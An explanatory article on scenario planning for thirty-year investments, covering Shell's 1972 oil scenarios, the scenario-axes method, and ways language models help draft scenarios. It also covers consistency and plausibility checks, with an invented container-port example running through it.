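# Scenario planning with language models for long-term investment decisions: how scenarios are built and how their quality is judged

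## What scenario planning is and why long-term investors use it

Scenario planning is a method of preparing a decision for several possible futures when nobody can say which will happen. Planners describe a few ways the present could develop, in words, numbers or both, and test their plans against each one. Each description is a scenario, and the scenarios used for one decision form a scenario set. Government agencies in the United States and France began using the method in the 1950s for policies with effects lasting decades, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the late 1960s. In a survey cited in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it by 1981.

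Building scenarios by hand is slow. Experts meet in a workshop, argue about what matters, and usually produce three to five scenarios, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating the process. Language models, programs that write text in response to instructions, can draft many more in minutes, and companies, governments and risk teams have begun using them to do so. It is not yet clear whether these drafts are good enough to guide investments that last thirty years.

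### How a scenario differs from a forecast

Suppose a port authority is deciding whether to build a container terminal. Its forecaster's best estimate is that traffic will grow by 3 per cent a year, reaching 2.4 times its present level after thirty years. In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster keeps the same model and changes one input to see how much the result changes. If traffic grows by 1 per cent a year instead, it reaches only 1.35 times its present level, and a terminal sized for the forecast is almost half empty. A stress test is a calculation of what a bank or portfolio would lose in a prescribed bad scenario. For example, the bank that lent the money for the terminal might estimate its losses if world trade fell by a fifth.

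A scenario adds a reason why several things change together. For example, a neighbouring country opens a rival port, and two shipping lines merge and send their largest ships there. The existing container terminal is left to compete for the small vessels that carry containers onward, a business with different customers and lower fees. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) similarly treats oil at 20 dollars a barrel in one case and 40 in another as the same forecast under two assumptions, rather than two scenarios.

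Forecasts are often accurate, which is part of the problem with them. Pierre Wack, the economist who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasters mostly assume a world like today's, so they fail when the world shifts, which is when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. This example shows that forecasters can miss turning points, but not that scenario writers catch them.

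Scenario planners also tend to leave probabilities out. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible because the purpose is to prepare for each one. A scenario set can show which plans would fail in a particular future, but without probabilities investors cannot compute an expected return or work out how much protection against that future is worth.

### Deep uncertainty and the thirty-year asset

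Planning without probabilities makes sense only when good ones are unavailable. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. A car insurer does not face deep uncertainty, because it can count thousands of similar accidents a year. Phadnis and colleagues describe strategic decisions with a phrase from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg and two co-authors, "decision making under ambiguity, where almost nothing is given or easily determined".

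A port or toll road that must earn its money back over thirty years is hard to forecast. There is little data, since container shipping began in 1956 and has completed only two thirty-year periods, and a new road has no traffic record at all. A port authority may build only one large terminal in a generation, so its errors do not average out, and a planner who makes a thirty-year forecast at forty learns the result at seventy. Planners also cannot list every possible outcome, because the toll road's income depends on rival roads not yet planned, future fuel taxes and how many people will still commute.

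The port's owner cannot move or resell concrete once it is poured. Cornelius and colleagues point out that a company that invests gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed its mind. They therefore combine scenarios with real options analysis, which values the right to make a later investment, much like an option on a share. The port might buy land for a second berth now and build on it only if the traffic comes. Scenarios can help planners notice such options, decide when to use them and estimate their value.

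Phadnis and colleagues call transport infrastructure an ideal setting for scenario planning because it takes years to plan and build and then stays in use for many more. In workshops at American transport agencies, experts judged highways, rail lines and port projects against several scenarios for the next thirty years. They separated robust investments, which were useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none, from contingent ones, which were useful in some scenarios and wasteful in others. This sorting doesn't require assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The field experiments tested how much the exercise changed the experts' minds.

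### Shell's scenarios of 1972

Scenario planning grew out of military planning. Herman Kahn, an American defence strategist known for arguing that a country could survive a thermonuclear war, wrote scenarios about such wars and later offered the technique to companies through his think tank, the Hudson Institute. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) links the companies' interest to a growing distrust of calculated forecasts, which extended recent trends and left out political and social upheaval. Shell had such a forecasting system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which covered the next six years. In 1967 the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took part in an exercise under Kahn that extended to the year 2000, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021).

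In 1971, Shell's planners produced four scenarios: existing trends continued, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, economic growth was low, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios were internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not act on them. The planners then asked what each producing country would want. Their key finding, according to Wack, was that no country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend much more oil income usefully. Saudi Arabia, with huge reserves and a small economy, would gain more by leaving oil in the ground than by pumping all that its customers wanted. Wack concluded that a supply squeeze was almost certain to come at some point. He called such an event a predetermined element and compared it to a flood that people downstream can foresee after heavy rain on the upper Ganges.

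In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to senior management. In the three A scenarios, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when oil companies and producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement. Private companies dealt with the shortage in one, governments intervened in another, and in the third nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. In the three B scenarios there was enough oil. B1 required ten years of low growth. B2 required producers and consumers all to act with great foresight. B3, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil province at once, producers content to exhaust their fields for money they could not use, and no accident or war that required spare capacity. Wack included the B scenarios largely to discredit them, by showing Shell's managers what they had to believe to keep expanding as before.

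War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices quadrupled. Shell (2013) credits its 1973 scenarios with establishing its reputation for scenario planning. The planners got the direction and mechanism right, but the disruption came about two years earlier than they had projected, and even their highest price was too low. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the scenario books for *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). The highest price in the January 1973 book was 6.15 dollars a barrel, in the scenario named "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had earlier given Shell's chairman a personal guess of 10 to 12 dollars, and he writes that the actual rise was in line with what the two of them had expected.

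Other oil companies also foresaw the danger. Andersson mentions a BP study that predicted OPEC, the producers' cartel, would restrict supply, and Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, finds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. If companies without Wack's method saw the same danger, Shell's foresight cannot be credited entirely to that method.

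Shell's response to the warning is harder to establish. Wack admits that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He says that a sharper version, built around the image of a canoeist approaching rapids, won managers over in 1973, but Jefferson dates the first appearance of "the Rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Fosbrook questions the connection between the scenarios and Shell's financial success, and attributes much of the legend to business journalists and publishers who had an interest in selling the technique. Turnbull, working from Wack's papers, replies that the scenarios did influence the company. Both may be right, since the scenarios could have influenced Shell's decisions without making them profitable. For example, Jefferson traces Shell's costly purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business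 in 1973 to the early scenario work, and Shell left that venture in 1981.

The Shell episode involves one company and one crisis, and we can't know how Shell would have done without scenarios. It is decent evidence that planners who study the motives of the main actors can foresee a break that they would miss by extending a trend. The evidence that scenario planning makes companies richer is weak, and the episode has little bearing on scenarios written by language models. Two former Shell planners, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that prediction was never really the point.

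A later Shell case fits their view better. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, followed the company's oil and gas project off the Russian island of Sakhalin from 1994 to 2016. The scenarios missed some major events, but they included the growing importance of gas and pipelines, and a Russian government intent on control. Vecchiato argues that managers who had thought these possibilities through reacted faster than foreign rivals. In 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. He began collecting data in 2002, which is better than relying on memory, but there is again no comparison company. The assessment also depends on the time horizon, because Shell announced in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, that it would leave the project.

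### The scenario-axes method, step by step

The planners of 1972 had no fixed method. Most workshops now follow the scenario-axes method, which Phadnis and colleagues describe as standard and trace to a 1991 book by Peter Schwartz, a later head of Shell's scenario team. It starts from a question that includes a decision and a date, such as "Should this port build a deep-water berth that must pay for itself by 2056?" A question like "What is the future of shipping?" is too vague.

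The group then lists drivers, the factors whose values separate one future from another: trade volume, ship size, rival ports, environmental rules, wages, automation. It ranks them by how much they matter to the decision and by how uncertain they are. Drivers that matter but are fairly predictable, such as the region's ageing population, are the same in every scenario. The two that are both important and most uncertain become the axes. Each axis gets two contrasting values, which gives four combinations. For the port, they might be the following.

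| | Largest ships call here | Largest ships call at a rival port |
|---|---|---|
| **Regional trade grows** | Main gate | Feeder port |
| **Regional trade stagnates** | Survivor | Empty quay |

The axes have to be independent. If stagnating trade always drove the largest ships away, "Survivor" could not happen and the group would need another driver. Once all four scenarios are plausible, somebody writes a narrative for each, explaining who does what, and in what order, between now and 2056, and usually adds numbers for traffic and income.

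Finally, the group tests its plans against all four scenarios. The deep-water berth pays off in "Main gate" and perhaps in "Survivor", but would be wasted in the right-hand column, so it is a contingent investment. A rail link to inland factories earns something in nearly every scenario. Land for a later berth costs little and preserves the option to build one. Planners can also calculate regret, the gap between what a choice earns in a scenario and what the best choice for that scenario would have earned. Shell's team did something similar with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil crisis arrived five or fifteen years late, to see how much the company would regret preparing too soon.

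This simplicity leaves out many possible futures. Two axes with two values each give four futures, while ten drivers with two values each would give 1,024. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a model of six countries. The countries form fifteen pairs, each at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible combinations, and a workshop would look at four. Wack criticized the grid for a different reason. While still at Shell's French company, he had built one with natural gas plentiful or scarce on one axis and France's restrictive oil rules kept or relaxed on the other. He found that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. The grid was useful for asking better questions, but the useful answers came later, from working out which of the apparent uncertainties were already settled.

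### What makes a scenario good

Abdelwahed and colleagues list five criteria for judging scenarios, which the field has more or less settled on. Four apply to a single scenario. A plausible scenario could happen, even if it is unlikely. An internally consistent scenario has no parts that contradict one another; their example of a failure is an oil embargo that stays in force after the cartel enforcing it has split. A relevant scenario offers specific insight into the decision at hand, so the same text can be relevant to a port and useless to a hospital. A challenging scenario goes against what the organisation conventionally expects. The fifth criterion, differentiation, requires the scenarios in a set to differ in structure, rather than being "high", "medium" and "low" versions of one story.

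These criteria conflict with each other. The more a scenario challenges its readers, the less plausible they are likely to find it. Shell's managers in 1972 would probably have found the comfortable B scenarios more plausible than the A scenarios that came closer to events. B3 would fail the plausibility test, yet Wack thought it one of his best teaching tools. None of the five criteria requires a scenario to be right, and nobody can check a thirty-year scenario in time to use the result. Judging a set of scenarios therefore requires a way to measure the criteria in advance or some substitute for waiting to see what happens.

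### What a language model supplies

A language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole pages by repeating this prediction. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, and many current systems can also search the web and run calculations. Its output depends on the training text, the instructions and any documents the user supplies, and the same request can produce a different answer each time.

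A language model can help with scenario planning in four ways, which match the steps of the axes method. It can list drivers, write the narratives, add numbers to them (a growth rate, a price path, sometimes a probability), and criticise, by looking for contradictions in a draft or for futures in which a plan would fail. Doing one of these well is poor evidence that a model can do another well. For example, it may write a persuasive story of a port's decline but attach traffic figures that do not fit it. Abdelwahed and colleagues, who use a rule-based planning program instead, object that language models' narratives read smoothly but often lose their consistency, and that invented facts make them less believable.

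## How language models are used to build scenarios

Planners who worry that a language model's narratives will contradict themselves can still use it for other tasks, such as identifying the assumptions behind current plans and combining drivers into possible futures before any narrative is written. Planners have set up these tasks in several ways, from typing one question to running a program that searches thousands of chains of events, and each tends to fail in a different way.

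### Six jobs for a model

Every investment plan assumes a baseline future, which often nobody has written down. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call this baseline the "ghost scenario" in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. In the two projects they describe, at the Finnish food company Fazer and the British insurer Unum, planners collected the assumptions from interviews and strategy papers, then used a model to look for evidence for and against them. One prompt told the model to act as an expert scenario planner and give arguments for and against a named assumption, with links to sources. A model could also collect the assumptions, but it would miss any that managers never write down.

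To find drivers, planners often question experts, sometimes by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between them. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaces the panel with a language model. It identified geopolitical tension, economic disparities, regulation and ethics as drivers of generative AI's future. A non-expert would probably name these too. Simulating the experts avoids participant fatigue, but the study lists three weaknesses: the model's knowledge stops at a certain date, it has biases, and its answers depend on the starting conditions. The last weakness matters a good deal for a thirty-year investment, because slightly different starting conditions could lead the model to omit the driver that decides the outcome.

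Combining drivers is harder because the number of combinations grows so fast. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, divide the work between a model and an ordinary program. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview write a discussion among five imaginary experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, in which the experts were to challenge one another before agreeing. The discussion produced 15 drivers with three possible states each, which allow about 14 million combinations. The model then scored how strongly each state of one driver hinders or helps each state of another, from −3 to +3.

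For any combination of driver states, the program can add up the scores that each driver's state receives from all the other drivers. The combination is consistent if no driver would score higher in a different state. For a port, an unsafe strait might give a score of +3 to ships taking another route and −3 to ships staying. A future with an unsafe strait and unchanged traffic would fail the test unless scores from other drivers outweighed these. Ross and Ross run many simulations to 2050 in five-year steps, varying the scores at random, and by more where the simulated experts were less confident.

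Ross and Ross warn that passing the test does not guarantee a coherent narrative. The scores describe influences between pairs of drivers, but a story also needs people with reasons to act as it requires. The method also does not explicitly model breaks in which the influences themselves change, though such breaks are a serious possibility over thirty years. One model plays all five experts, so they may share blind spots from its training text however much they argue. Ross and Ross mention that several different models could play the experts instead.

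Another simulated panel turns the chosen pathway into numerical inputs for energy models, such as demand and carbon prices. A language model can produce a figure for any narrative, and the figure alone doesn't show whether it came from data, a calculation or a common phrase. Ross and Ross therefore keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so that readers can trace each number to the argument behind it. The number may still be wrong, but critics can dispute the argument.

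Language models write narratives easily. At one of the companies that Ramirez and colleagues followed, workshop participants produced descriptions of 200 to 300 words, which a model then expanded. One prompt asked for a more captivating version, which can make a scenario more gripping without making it more plausible. Another asked for a second opinion on the draft, including reasons why that future might not happen. Asking for this kind of critique is the easiest use to add to an existing process, since planners need only paste in the scenarios they already have.

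The table compares four ways of arranging these jobs.

| Design | Inputs | Steps | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One question | The model answers once | A few short futures | The futures vary one obvious driver |
| Staged exchange | A plan, its assumptions and the planners' own knowledge | People and model list drivers, draft and object in turn | A few developed scenarios | People steer the model towards what they already believe |
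| Generation from documents | Hundreds or thousands of pages | A model extracts statements, software merges duplicates and groups the rest, and a model drafts | Draft scenarios with links to sources | The scenarios contain only what the documents discuss |
| Searched model of events | A map of causes and effects, plus current news | A program finds chains of events and groups them | Groups of chains, with early signs to watch for | Nothing outside the map can appear |

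### Three futures from one prompt

An invented port handles 1 million containers a year and has room for 1.3 million. In 2026 its owner is considering an expansion to 2.3 million, which must pay for itself over thirty years. The strategy team gives a language model this prompt: "Write three scenarios for our container business to 2056, so that we can decide on the expansion." A shortened version of the output follows.

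| Scenario | Yearly growth in trade | Containers in 2056 | Use of the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trade | 4 per cent | 3.2 million | Full after about 21 years |
| Steady trade | 2.5 per cent | 2.1 million | Nearly full by 2056 |
| Weak trade | 0.5 per cent | 1.2 million | Never needed |

If a language model describes three futures with strong, steady and weak trade, it might add details such as a recession in one and a new factory in another. The futures would still differ in only one underlying number, so together they would amount to a sensitivity analysis. The way models generate text probably encourages this, because a model produces each sentence to fit what it has already written. Once the first future is "strong trade", "steady" and "weak" are the natural continuation.

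A single prompt can produce scenarios with different causes. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) asked a model for three events that could make business schools obsolete or sharply reduce demand for them. The model suggested personalised teaching by advanced AI, employers who prefer practical skills to degrees, and students who choose online courses and short credentials. The causes differ, but in each one something replaces the degree. None involves a shrinking population of young people or a government that stops issuing student visas. When asked how a school could thrive in the AI scenario, the model recommended partnerships with AI companies, which the paper notes a human decision-maker could have missed.

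A planner can also ask a language model for thirty scenarios instead of three, but someone then has to choose among them, and many may be similar because they come from the same model. Adding structure to the prompt helps in some settings. In *Nuclear Security*, a master's thesis on emergency drills for sites with radioactive material, Iob (2024) found that drills generated from a simple prompt lacked important information such as a detailed timeline. The drills were closer to expert-written ones when the prompt gave a general structure. Drills last hours rather than decades, so this is only indirect evidence about investment scenarios.

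Staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, have published a guide to preparing scenarios "in a flash" for strategy meetings. They wrote it for experienced futurists and call the techniques experimental and unproven. Limiting the audience makes sense because beginners are less likely than experts to notice when three scenarios share one driver.

### A staged exchange finds the missing driver

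The port's team could instead ask the model for drivers before any scenarios. The new prompt reads: "List what could decide whether the expansion earns its cost by 2056. For each item, state what the attached business plan assumes. Do not write scenarios yet." The output, again invented and shortened, has five items.

- Trade volume: the plan assumes growth of 2.5 per cent a year.
- Ship size: the plan assumes ships no larger than today's.
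- Rival ports: the plan assumes that none opens nearby.
- Labour: the plan assumes that automation cuts crews by a third.
- Shipping route: the plan does not mention it.

The three trade scenarios all left out the last item. Sixty per cent of the port's containers only change ships there, because the main shipping lane passes the coast. So the team asks the model for a fourth scenario: "Trade grows at 2.5 per cent as planned, but the main route moves away. Explain who moves it, why, and in what order." In the reply, attacks in a strait on the route begin in 2031, insurers raise their prices, and the shipping lines take another route. By 2056 the port handles only its own region's cargo, about 840,000 containers a year.

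Then the team asks the model why this could not happen. The objection in the output is that the longer route takes more fuel and time, so the lines would return as soon as the strait was safe. This is a good objection, so the team asks for a revision that answers it. In the revision, two of the lines buy a stake in a terminal on the longer route in 2034 and keep using that route after the strait reopens. The scenario now depends on that purchase. If nobody can explain why the lines would make it, the team should drop the scenario or shorten the diversion.

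Traffic in the fourth scenario ends lower than in "weak trade", even though trade grows exactly as planned. The fourth scenario also changes the owner's question from how much to build to whether the shipping lines will commit traffic in advance.

Such a diversion is plausible. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that container lines began avoiding the Red Sea in December 2023 after attacks on ships and were still taking the longer route at the start of 2026. The port's exchange does not show how often this method works. A single prompt might have identified the route change, and the list of drivers might have omitted it. But the staged version adds a step where the port can compare the list with its business plan and see what the plan leaves out.

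Ramirez and colleagues likewise advise using a thread of prompts rather than a single request. They prefer "AI-in-the-loop" to "human-in-the-loop", meaning that people do the reasoning and call on the model where it helps. This demands a lot of users, who they admit may have biases or know too little to judge the output. The companies they followed brought in outside experts or went back to the original documents.

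*Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) identifies three ways in which innovation managers use ChatGPT for scenarios: they delegate the task fully, look for confirmation of their beliefs, or retrieve information to support their own thinking. Seeking confirmation is a particular danger when a manager builds scenarios through a series of prompts, because the manager chooses each question. A port manager who wants an expansion can keep asking for arguments in its favour until a scenario that counts against it looks implausible.

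### Generation from a body of documents

A team can rely less on its own questions by starting from documents. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* (Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which an Australian state government tried this. According to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the Queensland University of Technology, the pilot analysed thousands of pages of policy documents in weeks rather than months. It produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

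Generally, a model reads each document and extracts statements about trends and risks. Many statements repeat each other in different words, so software converts each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and merges statements whose lists are very similar. It then groups the remaining statements into themes, and a model drafts scenarios from the themes. Experts check the drafts and trace claims back to the documents. According to QUT, removing duplicates cut the manual work of extraction by 95.2 per cent.

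That figure measures labour saved, and it would be just as high if the software had wrongly merged distinct statements. "Lines may leave the strait" and "lines may charge more for using the strait" are close in wording and subject, but only the first would empty the port. A rare warning is the easiest statement to lose this way, because few others make the same point and it resembles a common remark. Doubling the number of scenarios doesn't show that they are more diverse either, because eight drafts from one set of themes could differ less than four that a workshop chose for contrast.

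The larger weakness is that the documents contain what officials and consultants have already thought worth discussing, so the method covers current debate well but is poor at finding what the debate has missed. QUT suggests using a model's inventions, usually called hallucinations, to explore imaginative or extreme futures. It also recommends that planners be able to trace insights back to source documents. Planners can do both only if they mark which parts of a scenario have a source and which the model made up.

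### A program that searches a model of events

*IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes a different approach, which predates today's chatbots. Experts draw maps of causes and effects, and a planning program searches the maps for sequences of arrows that lead from a starting point to an effect on the company.

One example chain starts with high inflation. The local currency falls against the dollar, exporters gain from this, a commodity's price drops, businesses earn less, and clients invest less in IBM's products. Experts rate each link's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, and the program gives highly rated links a low weight. It then looks for the chains with the lowest total weight that also explain the news items a user has selected. It can leave an item unexplained, but this adds a penalty of five times the weight of a medium link. The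 penalty keeps the program from ignoring the news, but if it were too large, the program would build long, unlikely chains to explain every item.

The search returns many chains, about a thousand in the pilot. Software groups similar chains and presents three to six groups, each as a scenario. For each scenario, the user sees the effects on the business, a graph of the chains, and early signs that appear only in that scenario. The teams in the pilot considered the graph essential because it showed them why the program had produced a scenario. A narrative written by a language model has no equivalent to this graph unless somebody builds one.

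A chain of arrows can be unreasonable even when each arrow is reasonable. For example, a small country's weaker currency may help its exporters without changing the world price of anything. Ross and Ross's scores have the same problem because they also describe links in pairs. The search is also limited to the arrows on the map. If the port's map has no arrow from an unsafe strait to a moved shipping route, the program cannot produce the fourth scenario.

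One risk expert, with an assistant and advice from others, needed three months to build the maps for IBM's pilot. The pilot teams reported that about 80 per cent of the scenarios identified implications that directly or indirectly affected their business. Sohrabi and colleagues had no earlier process to compare this with, and they collected no detailed feedback on each scenario. Teams exposed to frequent political and economic change found the tool more useful than teams in stable conditions did. *Planning-based Scenario Generation for Enterprise Risk Management*, an earlier account of the pilot by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, adds that the experts had to keep updating the maps. Several of the seven teams also asked for confidence levels or at least a ranking, which scenario planners usually decline to give.

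*IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a new version of this design that adds a language model to build the map. The user supplies documents and a few starting risks. A small model, trained to find answers in a text, responds to questions such as "What does X cause?", and its answers become new entries on the map. People can then remove errors, merge different wordings of the same event and rate the links.

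In a client's test on company annual reports, the system was much faster than experts. It processed 293 documents in four hours and extracted 1,775 cause-and-effect pairs, while the experts got through 22 documents and extracted 34 pairs. The client estimated that a map and ten scenarios would take about 11 hours instead of 3,800 hours of human work. The system found about six pairs per document, compared with the experts' one and a half. Either the experts missed most of the links or the system recorded many that they would have rejected, and the paper gives no accuracy figure to show which.

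Ross and Ross need no documents because their model supplies both the drivers and the scores. Polyscene, by Abdelwahed and colleagues, instead keeps hand-written rules but drops IBM's ranking by likelihood so that it does not favor familiar futures.

### Raw material or finished scenarios

In *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, Spaniol and Rowland (2023) noted that ChatGPT could already generate scenarios on almost any topic at almost no cost, and asked whether the results met the usual definitions of a scenario. They concluded that such tools can supply useful "raw material" if the user knows how to prompt for it, but are unlikely to replace scenario writers fully. Their argument rests on practical experience with the tools of early 2023 rather than a test.

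*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) argues that AI should complement policymakers' judgement, not replace it. Picavet and colleagues' project found that governments need to take a balanced approach to automation, and QUT's summary of the project adds that experts must check the output and put it in context. In a World Economic Forum survey (2025), most foresight practitioners said they use AI, mainly to save time.

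Practice has nonetheless moved beyond "raw material". Some of the managers Zoccarato and colleagues studied delegate the whole task. Ross and Ross present their process as an alternative or a supplement to conventional methods. It can run from the choice of drivers to the final numbers without human intervention, although experts can step in at any stage. Their German case is a proof of concept. It shows that a model can do every step, which Spaniol and Rowland had doubted, but not whether an investor should rely on the result.

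People would still have a reason to help build scenarios even if the model were perfect. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, an article on workshops that use generative AI, argues that participants should help create the material because doing so helps them form new ideas of what is possible. It cites Kees van der Heijden, a former Shell planner, for the view that scenarios need participation to take hold in an organisation. Most of Shell's critical decision centres, for instance, did not act on the 1972 scenarios. A port owner who noticed that the business plan never mentioned the shipping route is more likely to ask the shipping lines about it than one who receives the fourth scenario in a finished report.

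## Checks that can be made before the future arrives

Scoring rules, the formulas that grade probability forecasts, can be applied only once the outcome is known, which for the port's owner will not be until 2056. Some faults in a scenario set can be found much sooner. A scenario can contradict itself, start from a wrong account of the present, or repeat another scenario under a new title. Planners had formal checks for these faults long before language models, and the checks work the same way on a model's draft as on one written in a workshop.

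### Contradictions between drivers

Morphological analysis checks drivers for contradictions two at a time. Planners give each driver a few possible states and mark every pair of states that cannot occur together. A program then deletes every combination that contains a marked pair. With ten two-state drivers, one carelessly marked pair deletes 256 of the 1,024 combinations, a quarter of the total.

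Three of the port's drivers have two states each, which makes eight combinations. The strait is safe or unsafe, the main shipping route passes the port or has moved away, and the shipping lines own a stake in a terminal on the longer route or own none. A planner might mark "safe strait" and "route moved away" as a contradiction, since the lines would return once the danger had passed. This would delete two combinations. The one in which the lines own no stake should be deleted, but the other is consistent, because the lines stay away to use the terminal they have bought.

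Cross-impact balance, the test that Ross and Ross applied to their German scenarios, adds up the influences between factors instead of ruling out incompatible pairs. The Stuttgart research group that developed the method lists energy, climate and sustainability research as its typical fields on its website, ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*. Planners have also used cross-impact matrices for long-lived assets such as electricity grids. *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* reduces the many drivers of a grid's expansion to four consistent scenarios up to 2050.

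The matrix below is an invented example for the port, with scores from −3 to +3. Each row shows how strongly one state helps or hinders the states in the columns.

| | Route passes the port | Route has moved away | Lines own no stake | Lines own a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strait safe** | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Strait unsafe** | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Route passes the port** | | | +2 | −2 |
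| **Route has moved away** | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Lines own no stake** | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Lines own a stake** | −3 | +3 | | |

The strait needs no columns because neither of the other drivers affects the attacks. As a formula, the total score that state l of driver j receives from the other drivers is:

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j, l), summed over every driver i except j

Here C(i → j, l) is the influence of driver i's current state on state l of driver j. A combination passes if no driver has a state that scores higher than its current one.

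If the strait is safe, the route has moved away and the lines own no stake, "route passes the port" scores 2 + 0 = 2 and "route has moved away" scores −2 + 0 = −2. The combination fails the check because the route is in the lower-scoring state. If the lines do own a stake, the scores become 2 − 3 = −1 and −2 + 3 = 1, so the moved route is consistent. The stake is consistent too, because a moved route favours owning one. These results match the objection the model raised in the port's staged exchange and the revision that answered it.

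Three of the eight combinations pass. In one, the strait is safe, the ships call and nobody buys a stake. In the other two, the ships have gone and the shipping lines own a stake, whether or not the strait is safe.

The result depends on the scores. If the planners had given the stake an influence of 1 instead of 3, the scenario in which the strait reopens and the ships stay away would have failed. Ross and Ross account for this by varying the scores at random. The standard deviation of the variation runs from 0.2 for the most confident judgements to 1.5 for the least confident, and it grows by half between 2025 and 2050. They measure a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it stays consistent. This shows how much a scenario depends on doubtful scores, but it can't show that the scores are right. When one model supplies both the drivers and the scores, consistency means only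 that the scenario agrees with the model's other output.

Cross-impact balance looks for stable combinations, so it also rejects temporary states that a scenario may pass through. If the strait is unsafe, the route has moved and the lines own no stake, the combination is inconsistent under the matrix, because owning a stake would score higher. Yet the port's fourth scenario passes through this state between 2031, when the attacks begin, and 2034, when the lines buy a stake, and three years without ships could bankrupt a port. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that cross-impact balance and morphological analysis return an end state rather than a sequence of events. Ross and Ross do link their states into a sequence of five-year steps, but Germany's starting position in 2025 fails the test under their own matrix. Failing the test therefore doesn't make a future impossible.

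A scenario's numbers can also contradict one another, and a program can check this definitively. The port's "strong trade" scenario reaches 3.2 million containers in 2056, but the expanded port has room for only 2.3 million. The larger figure must therefore describe demand, and entering it as traffic would overstate income by more than a third. Ross and Ross's simulated panel does not enforce numerical consistency. For example, nothing in its discussion makes electricity's share of energy use match the figure for electricity demand, although Ross and Ross suggest an optional correction afterwards.

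### What a plausibility check can establish

A plausible scenario need only be possible, so the only sure way to reject one is to show that it cannot happen. This is easiest when the scenario is already wrong about the past. IAMC, a consortium of research groups that model the climate and the economy, publishes rules for checking long-term emissions scenarios. A scenario fails if its carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025 differ from the historical estimate by more than 20 per cent. For 2020, figures near the average for 2018 to 2022 also pass, because the pandemic made that year unusual. IAMC says that a scenario that fails such a test is impossible or has become so, often because it is old.

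These checks can remove most scenarios. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* started with more than 1,500 scenarios. Only a minority matched the trends of 2015 to 2025, and 162 remained after further checks of feasibility, plausibility and sustainability. The sustainability check suits a project that sets targets for climate policy, but an investor would want to keep some of the scenarios it rejects, because an unsustainable future can still happen.

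The port's team could write similar rules in an afternoon. For example, every scenario must start with 1 million containers in 2026, and none may show the present terminal handling more than 1.3 million. A language model can easily break the first rule by taking its starting figure from an old news article, and a program can check thousands of drafts for that mistake.

Rules about the future are weaker, because unprecedented things do happen. IAMC raises a concern about any scenario in which deforestation soon exceeds the highest rate on record, 16 million hectares a year in the 1990s. Such a rate is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but not by itself a reason to reject the scenario. A rule that kept oil prices within the range of the 1960s would have ruled out the price rise of 1973.

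The rules for checking scenarios also contain mistakes. IAMC's test of solar power compares the capacity in a scenario with installed capacity and market forecasts. It flagged too many scenarios because the capacities from several models were far too low for the amount of solar electricity in the same scenarios, so IAMC added an exception. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Guided Exploration*, an online guide to the same body of scenarios, calls its assessments "expert judgments, not objective facts" and lets users choose their own thresholds.

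Experts also revise their judgements of the range. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* explains that the highest emissions scenario in the new standard set is lower than in earlier sets, and that the lowest, on a preliminary estimate, no longer keeps warming under 1.5 degrees. These changes took about a decade, which is a third of the port's payback period.

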